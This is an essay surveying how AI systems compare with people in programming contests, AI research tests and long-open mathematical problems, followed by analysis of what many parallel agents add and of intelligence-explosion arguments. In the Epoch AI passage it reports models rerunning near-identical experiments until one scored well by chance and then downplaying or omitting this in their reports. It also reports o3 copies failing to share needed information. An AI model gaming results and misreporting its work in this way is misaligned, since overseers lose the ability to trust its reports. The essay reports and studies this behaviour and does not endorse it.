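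By the end of the 24 hours, both agents were climbing more slowly than the line, while the top contestants climbed faster than it over the longer contest. Making the agents faster would only make them level off sooner.

But RectJoin is only one problem, and the comparison favours people in two ways. The human curves show the top 10 and top 50 in the final standings, which selects people who were still improving near the end. Nobody ran the agents for two weeks, so the comparison would miss any late gains they might make.

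### Why an early lead runs out

METR (2026) proposes measuring the crossing point in money, because a laboratory pays for tokens, experiments and salaries out of the same budget. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress, and people would make more only with a larger budget.

METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Two regular contributors said in interviews that cutting the time by another 1% took roughly 16 hours of work, which METR rounds to $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The agents' expenditure horizons, the budgets above which paying a person was better value, ranged from $0 to $3,000. At the same wage, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of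 human work and an improvement of about 1.2%.

Even if an agent can beat people with $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly strips the branches it can reach, leaving little for a second run, while people pick slowly but can reach higher. One such harder-to-reach improvement was Muon, a training method that people invented during the speedrun. It cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, and developers have since adopted it widely.

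Newer models can make harder improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again. The dollar figures are rough. The estimate of the human cost relies heavily on two people's recollections, and METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

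### How the AtCoder finals turned around

AtCoder's world finals have a heuristic division, with open-ended problems like RectJoin, and an algorithm division, with problems that have exact answers. In 2025, an OpenAI model led the ten-hour heuristic contest for most of the day, but the programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won by 9.5%. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

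In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, the time people need to catch up with models on this kind of work rose from under ten hours to several days in a year.

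The algorithm contest lasted seven hours and had five problems, A to E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300. The system solved all five, while none of the 12 finalists solved C or E.

Speed mattered in this result. The system took about three hours to solve D and longer to solve E, so at a third of its speed it would have finished neither within seven hours. But the system doesn't look like just a faster finalist, because different problems were hard for it. It solved C in about an hour or less, yet people solved D but not C. This is weak evidence, since finalists choose how to spend their time and some may hardly have tried C.

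People can solve such problems with more time. AtCoder's problem setters need a correct solution to each algorithm problem before they can mark anyone's answer, and they don't have to find it in seven hours. But a setter can start from a clever idea and build a problem around it, which is easier than finding the idea from the problem.

Some of the systems' success comes from making many attempts. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The best student scored 498.27 under the same time limits. On the previous year's problems, training raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291. Letting it generate, test and refine many programs raised the score to 468, so this search accounted for slightly more than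 half of the improvement.

An agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, won a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people in December 2025. It made about 4,800 calls to language models and cost $1,300 to run. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected solving it to require an insight that comes from experimenting and that models usually lack. He didn't find that insight in the agent's logs. He thought people were still better at that part of the problem, but the agent had tried so many variations that it found a search method he had not foreseen.

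### Two tests of AI research

In October 2026, two tests of AI research produced results that seem to conflict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It has eight tasks, whose details are secret, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them all out. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

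Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, measured by the computing needed to reach the same score. If an expert's best result took all 40 hours of computing, Opus would typically match it after about 17. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the matching time could be anywhere from about nine to 35 hours.

This is some of the best evidence that models have an advantage other than speed, because the clock ran only while an experiment was using the chip. A model that thought quickly but chose poor experiments would have done badly. Thinking speed may still help a little, since a fast model can consider far more possibilities between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking instead of waiting, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the estimated range includes no gain.

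The results also don't show what would happen after 40 hours of computing. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, so newer models reach an expert's level much sooner. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

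Epoch AI gave models a more open problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 chip-hours, 75 times the TasteVal limit. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by borrowing from older work, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one run scored well by chance, and in their reports they played this down or left it out.

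GPT-6 Astra did better, but it had probably seen the human method in its training data and built on part of it. It still did not match the published result.

The two results are compatible because the tests compare models with different human achievements. In TasteVal, a model is compared with the best of about three experts who have a few days and a clear score to improve. In Epoch AI's test, it is compared with a paper successful enough to attract attention, and most researchers given the same chips would probably fail to match that paper's result too. The tests also used different models, and nobody has tried Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's problem.

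Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final TasteVal submissions by originality. Many combined published methods and some modified one, but none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so TasteVal provides little evidence about whether people would invent more with more time.

### Work without a clear score

Models do worse when they aren't told how their work will be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had known the scoring method, so part of the fall may be because the model faced harder conditions than they did. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance.

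METR tested judgement more directly in a November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to assess. The staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though the length of the coding and research tasks they can complete continued to grow exponentially.

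More thinking helps models judge research proposals, but they still do worse than people are estimated to do. TASTE, a test from Anthropic, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 chose correctly 48% of the time at low effort, no better than chance, and 60% at its highest effort. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

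Agents have also failed at whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. They had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Six days is a long time for an agent, so a tight deadline probably doesn't explain the failures.

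### Problems that people had for decades

People working without language models tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and did not succeed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

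Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis took even less human help. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and computer scientists had used it for decades to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation that month with no human input. But researchers had probably spent far more time building on the hypothesis than trying to refute it, so they had not really spent decades looking for this result.

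OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts in October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. With only one prompt, nobody steered the model, but it could still have reasoned for a long time and tried many ideas before answering.

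Fast models could not have found these proofs by search alone. They must also be good at choosing which steps to try, even if they then try a great many. Suppose a proof has 60 steps, and at every step two continuations look equally good but only one works. There are then 2^60 routes, or about a billion billion. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 is 20 billion tokens a second. At that rate, a year of output comes to about half a token per route, and famous proofs have far more than 60 steps.

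A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Fable by July 2026, also suggests that AI can contribute more than search. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Other results owe more to search. Between August and November 2026, people using AI raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions an equation has, from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

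A large budget also matters. According to MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026), two mathematicians using public models worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for a year without completing a solution. OpenAI then found one in days with about 10,000 agents.

### Faster minds or better ones?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass people. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds whose combined work far exceeds what any existing group can do. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates quality by comparing people with other animals; a chimpanzee could not do algebra even with unlimited time.

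The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is no such step above people. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, because they can create and understand any explanation. On his view, this ability is a threshold that people have crossed and chimpanzees have not. Another mind could then surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could use machines to get more of both.

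A person with enough paper and time could carry out a language model's calculations by hand and get the same answer, without needing to understand it. A small model with a billion weights needs about two billion calculations per token. At ten seconds each, that is about 630 years per token, and the 162 visible tokens of our matrix script would take about 100,000 years. In this sense people with unlimited time can always match a model, but that doesn't help anyone choose whom to employ.

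Deutsch's stronger claim is about understanding, and recent mathematics is consistent with it so far. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. In the same month, an internal Anthropic model refuted two other standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote up the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), simplifying and strengthening it. Alpöge's proof had 17 million lines when it came out, but a 76,000-line version appeared five days later. If a model's ideas were beyond human understanding, people should not have been able to improve on them so quickly. But the claim is hard to refute, because its supporters can say that people who fail to understand something need more time.

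Bostrom's categories are easier to test, since an experimenter can remove one advantage at a time. Slowing a model to a person's pace removes the speed advantage, and allowing only one copy removes the collective advantage. If the model still wins, it must be better in quality. Nobody has run exactly this experiment at AtCoder or in mathematics, where the systems had large amounts of computing. TasteVal comes closest, because it limits everyone to one experiment at a time and doesn't count time spent thinking. Being 2.3 times as efficient is a real advantage in quality, but a much smaller one than a person has over a chimpanzee.

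The crossing curves rule out the simplest version of the speed account, in which models are just faster people, because models level off before people do. Models are much faster than people, but they are better than experts at some parts of the work and worse at others. The mathematical proofs suggest that the parts they are better at now include some that people consider deep. Deutsch could reply that these proofs needed only speed and memory, but then his view would not change the prediction about who will solve the next problem.

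### Which people, and which code

Whether people match a model also depends on who they are. In 2025, *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues) tested agents on 40 AtCoder heuristic problems, and the best agent performed at the level of the top 6.8% of contestants. That put it ahead of most entrants, many of whom are professionals. Yet Sakana AI's agent ranked only 66th among active contestants over its whole record, even after its victory in December. A year ago, then, the best few dozen contestants could still beat models at this work, but the average contestant mostly could not.

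Giving average contestants unlimited time would raise their scores, but probably not to the level of the finalists. Even experts scored zero in 18% of their eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench tasks, while 24% of attempts matched or beat the strong solutions that METR had prepared. Some of those who scored zero may have needed only another hour, but others may have lacked knowledge that takes years to acquire.

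These contests also test only whether a program gives the right answer or a high score, and nobody has to extend the program later. The open-source maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automatic tests, though METR doesn't claim this is a permanent limit. Newer agents did somewhat better in the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR judged about 70% of the best models' contributions good enough to merge by the maintainer's standards.

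Nobody has yet compared how people and current agents perform over time at writing maintainable code, with both getting the same feedback for days or weeks. An experienced programmer on a familiar project would probably still do better, since much of the work is anticipating what the project will need later. But that is a guess based on older agents.

### A verdict for each kind of task

The table separates the time limits that researchers and contest organisers have used from the much longer periods that "unlimited time" implies.

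| Kind of task | Within the limits tested | With much more time |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems with exact answers | Models beat the best people | People can probably match most answers, but cannot improve on a correct one |
| Programs that compete for the highest score | Models beat the best people | Uncertain. People overtook early 2026 models within two weeks |
| Code that people must maintain | Models are faster, but reviewers reject much of their work | People probably do better |
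| Experiments on a set AI research question | The best model is ahead of experts | Unknown beyond 40 hours of computing |
| Inventing a new research method | Models fall well short of a successful paper | The best people do better |
| Long-open mathematical problems | Models solve some in days | Models, sometimes with a mathematician, have succeeded where decades of human work had not |
| Judging ideas and designing useful tests | People do better | People probably do better |

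In a growing part of mathematics, people therefore can't match the models on any timescale that matters to a mathematician. The best programmers may still write correct code as well as the models or better, but they now need days to match what a model does in hours. People with enough time are most likely to do as well or better at work that is hard to score, where the models' main problem is poor judgement.

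## What do many copies add when they work on one task?

Ten thousand copies of a model can write ten thousand matrix scripts in about the time one copy takes to write one, but they can't write a single script ten thousand times as fast, because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that ran ten thousand times as fast could do both. Most large projects include some work that a team can divide up and some that has to happen in order.

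### The work that has to happen in order

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. Let s be the share of the job that has to happen in sequence and N the number of workers. If one worker takes one unit of time, N workers take s for the sequential part and (1 − s) / N for the rest. *Amdahl's law* follows:

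speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, including five hours of steps that can't be divided among agents, such as choosing a plan and combining the results. A thousand agents could finish the other 95 hours of work in about six minutes, but the project would still take 5.1 hours, making them only 19.6 times as fast as one agent. Adding more agents could never make the project more than 20 times as fast, because the five hours would remain. One agent running a thousand times as fast would finish the whole project in six minutes.

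| Sequential share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

Real teams do worse than this, because their members also have to read each other's messages and merge their work. If every agent adds a share c of the original time in this way, the total becomes:

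time = s + (1 − s) / N + c × N

The time is shortest when N is the square root of (1 − s) / c. If each agent adds six minutes, or 0.1%, to the 100-hour project, the fastest team has about 31 agents and finishes in about 11 hours. A team of 1,000 would take 105 hours, longer than one agent would take alone.

### 880,000 agent-hours on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, named for the equations that describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

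Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running by one agent. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take about 750,000 agent-hours at Astra's speed of 48 tokens a second. However, OpenAI used a stronger internal model, which may have run at a different speed.

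OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some looked for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and others for an example in which it breaks down. Other agents worked on easier problems, including a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

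Several of these steps had to happen in order. The agents could not build on the Euler solution before it existed, and Astra could not check the finished proof before the search ended. Checking took 17 of the 105 hours. If checking could not have gone faster, an unlimited number of agents searching for the proof would have made the project at most 6.2 times as fast.

The agents also spent most of their time working separately. They sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Writing that many tokens takes about 17 minutes at Astra's speed. Consulting every other agent individually would have taken far more messages, because 10,000 agents form nearly 50 million pairs.

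Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison, a software developer, calculated that OpenAI used 300 billion tokens on all the problems, which would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, or roughly $7 per agent-hour.

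It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI did not report giving the same problem to one agent, or to a hundred. Suppose each agent, working independently, had a one in 2,000 chance of finding the proof in 88 hours. By the formula for repeated sampling, 10,000 agents would succeed 99% of the time, while one agent would need about 20 years on average. The copies would then have added only speed, but enough to make an impractical project feasible within a week. If each agent had no chance of finding the proof alone, extra copies could have helped only by combining their ideas.

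People had also done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that breaks down. But the prize problem requires the outside force on the fluid to be smooth, and theirs was not. Making it smooth was the main step left, so the 100 years of agent time produced the last part of a longer project.

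### The dispute over concurrent work

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says that it began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that it later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work the pair did with OpenAI's models.

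OpenAI denies this. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with first solving the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, while its agents solved the version without one.

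Even if OpenAI learned from the rumours only that such a problem could be solved, that would still have helped it decide where to put 10,000 agents. The evidence public by the time of these reports was not enough to determine whether it learned more.

### Teams against single agents

Controlled experiments are better for measuring what extra agents add. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *independent* teams, the agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their results. In *centralised* teams, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated, and *hybrid* teams had both a coordinator and direct contact between members.

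The current version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team and test. The table shows the average success rate of single agents on each test, and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
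| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis can be split into parts that agents work on at the same time. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft test, each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the materials and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the building, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

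Errors also spread more easily when nobody compares the agents' work. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, centralised teams on 54% and independent teams on 63%, which is only about 1.2 times the rate for single agents. The independent teams had no way to choose among their results, so even an imperfect checker would probably have helped them.

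A more important limitation is that each team had the same total budget as a single agent, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so members of larger teams had fewer tokens each. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote an average of about 13 million tokens each. The experiment shows how best to use a small, fixed budget, but someone in a hurry may be willing to pay for a team that uses ten times as many tokens.

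Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and the software and command-line tests used 20 tasks each. But if the pattern is real, then as models improve, teams will help less often on the same work. They may still help on harder problems, where even the best single agent usually fails.

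### How large a team should be

Coordination grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns that teams of n agents took in total:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Each time a large team doubles in size, it takes about 3.3 times as many turns. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent took a measured average of 7.2. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents.

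In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of the same model discuss a question for three rounds. Before writing, each copy read everything the others had written. Going from two copies to eight raises the number of messages from six to 24, but the number of times a copy has to read an earlier message rises from 15 to 276, or about 18 times as many.

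Adding copies first raised and then lowered the accuracy of larger models, while small models generally did worse in teams. To test whether longer conversations were reducing accuracy, Li and colleagues padded every discussion to the same length with neutral text. Teams of Qwen2.5-72B still scored 61% on abstract algebra with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Those percentages come from 17 questions asked three times each, so the difference between four and eight copies is only four answers out of 51. The models were also old by 2026, and the best team size for current ones could be quite different.

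The team size that looks best can also depend on what researchers measure. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and the researchers call this the most efficient size. But every team was building the same application, and the total number of tokens kept rising with team size. A firm that wanted to build the shop as cheaply as possible would have used one agent. Eight would be a better choice only if the larger team finished sooner or built a better shop, and the number of tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

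### When each agent knows only part of the answer

Teams seem most necessary when there is too much information for one model to read, but combining what the agents know can be the hardest part. In *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), between two and 100 agents each received part of a dataset and had to work out a single answer. Finding the largest number is fairly easy, because each agent can report its own largest. Sorting all the numbers is much harder, because any number might belong next to one that another agent holds.

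The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 62% on the easiest kind of task and 12% on the hardest. With 50 or more agents, no model succeeded on the hardest tasks. A single agent with all the data did much better. Even in teams of two, GPT-OSS-120B lost 15% to 49% of its single-agent success rate, depending on the kind of task. The agents exchanged a lot of information but often failed to combine it correctly.

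The test is strict because it requires every agent to have the complete answer, while an employer would usually need only one agent to have it. A program could also sort the numbers instantly. So *SILO-BENCH* is mainly evidence about agents that have to organise themselves, with no outside system to merge their results as Codex did for OpenAI.

Copies may also fail to share information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Each task needed several pieces, which the copies could request from each other without penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always requested and shared the information. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

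To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request, but only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So o3 could do the tasks, but it often didn't send what the other copies needed. Small rewards for sharing improved results for models with this problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones for teamwork, but the experiment shows that identical copies with the same instructions don't automatically cooperate.

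### Proofs that split into checkable parts

Large mathematical proofs avoid many of these problems once somebody has broken them into precisely stated steps. An agent can work on one step while assuming the others are true, even if nobody has proved them in Lean yet. Lean checks each step separately, so the other agents can use a step knowing only its statement, without reading the argument or trusting whoever wrote it.

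In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In September, Anthropic had published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher, according to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

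Both teams started from proofs that mathematicians had already written, so they had a list of steps to divide up. Some work still had to come first, such as choosing definitions. A poor definition may require changes to every step that uses it. Neither company compared its team with a single agent, so the speed-up from adding agents is unknown.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work, to formalise OpenAI's proof. Astra did it in 17 hours. A commenter on the post estimated that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million and that paying people would cost about ten times as much.

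### Would more copies speed up AI research?

AI companies hope to use many copies of their models to develop better models, which could then do the same. Some researchers expect this feedback loop to cause an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves faster and faster. Whether it happens depends partly on how much research thousands or millions of copies could do at once.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra copies add speed more than intelligence. They can solve many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. As one example, he cites OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He takes these figures from his September post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and they probably come from the charts of coding-agent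 use and experiments in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

The factor of 124 makes the returns look worse than they were, because the typical researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. If agent time had also grown 124-fold, it would have started at 0.025 workdays, and the total labour of people and agents would have grown fourfold, from 1.025 to 4.1 workdays. Fourfold growth is still much more than a factor of 1.6, but the gap is far smaller than the one Naam describes.

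The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of research. OpenAI notes that its computing supply grew too, so agents may account for only part of the increase. But agents may have helped researchers run better experiments or fix broken ones sooner, which the count would miss. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. If the people making decisions and the chips running experiments don't speed up, additional agents will mostly wait for them.

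Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds such limits into a model of economic growth. He is head of economics at Epoch AI. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell replaces this with a limit:

useful research = the smaller of (research available) and (research that can proceed in parallel)

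He gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays, since each step of a training run needs the result of the previous step. More chips allow more runs at once, but don't make any one run finish sooner.

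Trammell's limit, unlike the cap in Amdahl's law, can rise as technology improves. Better simulators, faster chips and better ways to organise agents would let more research happen at once. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of research, an explosion can happen as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than AI improves, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

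Trammell thinks AI agents could be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But the copies also share the model's biases. He suggests, for example, that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The argument for an intelligence explosion is based on how quickly AI software has improved. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every six months, and that this progress has probably outpaced the growth in the research effort behind it. More efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which could then improve the software further.

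A simple version of the argument shows why the rate matters. Suppose the efficiency of the software is proportional to the total research done so far, raised to the power r, and the number of automated researchers is proportional to that efficiency. Each doubling of the total research then takes this many times as long as the previous doubling:

2^(1 − r)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 23% longer, because the feedback is too weak to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought's evidence suggests that r is probably above 1.

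Forethought considers two obstacles that also matter to Trammell. A fixed supply of chips limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. Forethought expects more efficient software to shorten experiments and training runs, so progress could keep accelerating. This is plausible for experiments that researchers can run at a smaller scale, but less so for those whose results appear only in the largest models.

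Trammell mainly objects that past growth can't show what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly increased enormously. The historical data come from a period when companies hired people gradually and had time to find useful work for them. He accepts that the data are evidence for an explosion, but thinks the outcome also depends on how quickly the limit on parallel work can rise. Researchers have barely studied how quickly it can.

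Some people think, because of recent progress, that such limits won't delay AI for long. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this partly on advances in work that computers can check, such as mathematics. But a new training method may need weeks of experiments, while a proof can be checked as soon as an agent finishes it.

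Trammell suggests testing increasingly large groups of agents on the same research problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better organisation raises that size. METR's apple-picking analogy suggests that it could be small for identical copies, because the first run of an agent makes most of the easy improvements and leaves few for the second.

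## What can go wrong when many fast systems act in the same environment?

OpenAI could redirect or shut down all 10,000 of its Navier–Stokes agents. Nobody has that control over all the pricing programs of competing shops or the screening software of every employer in a city. Each owner manages its own system, but the systems depend on the same prices, job markets and information, so what one does changes the conditions for the rest.

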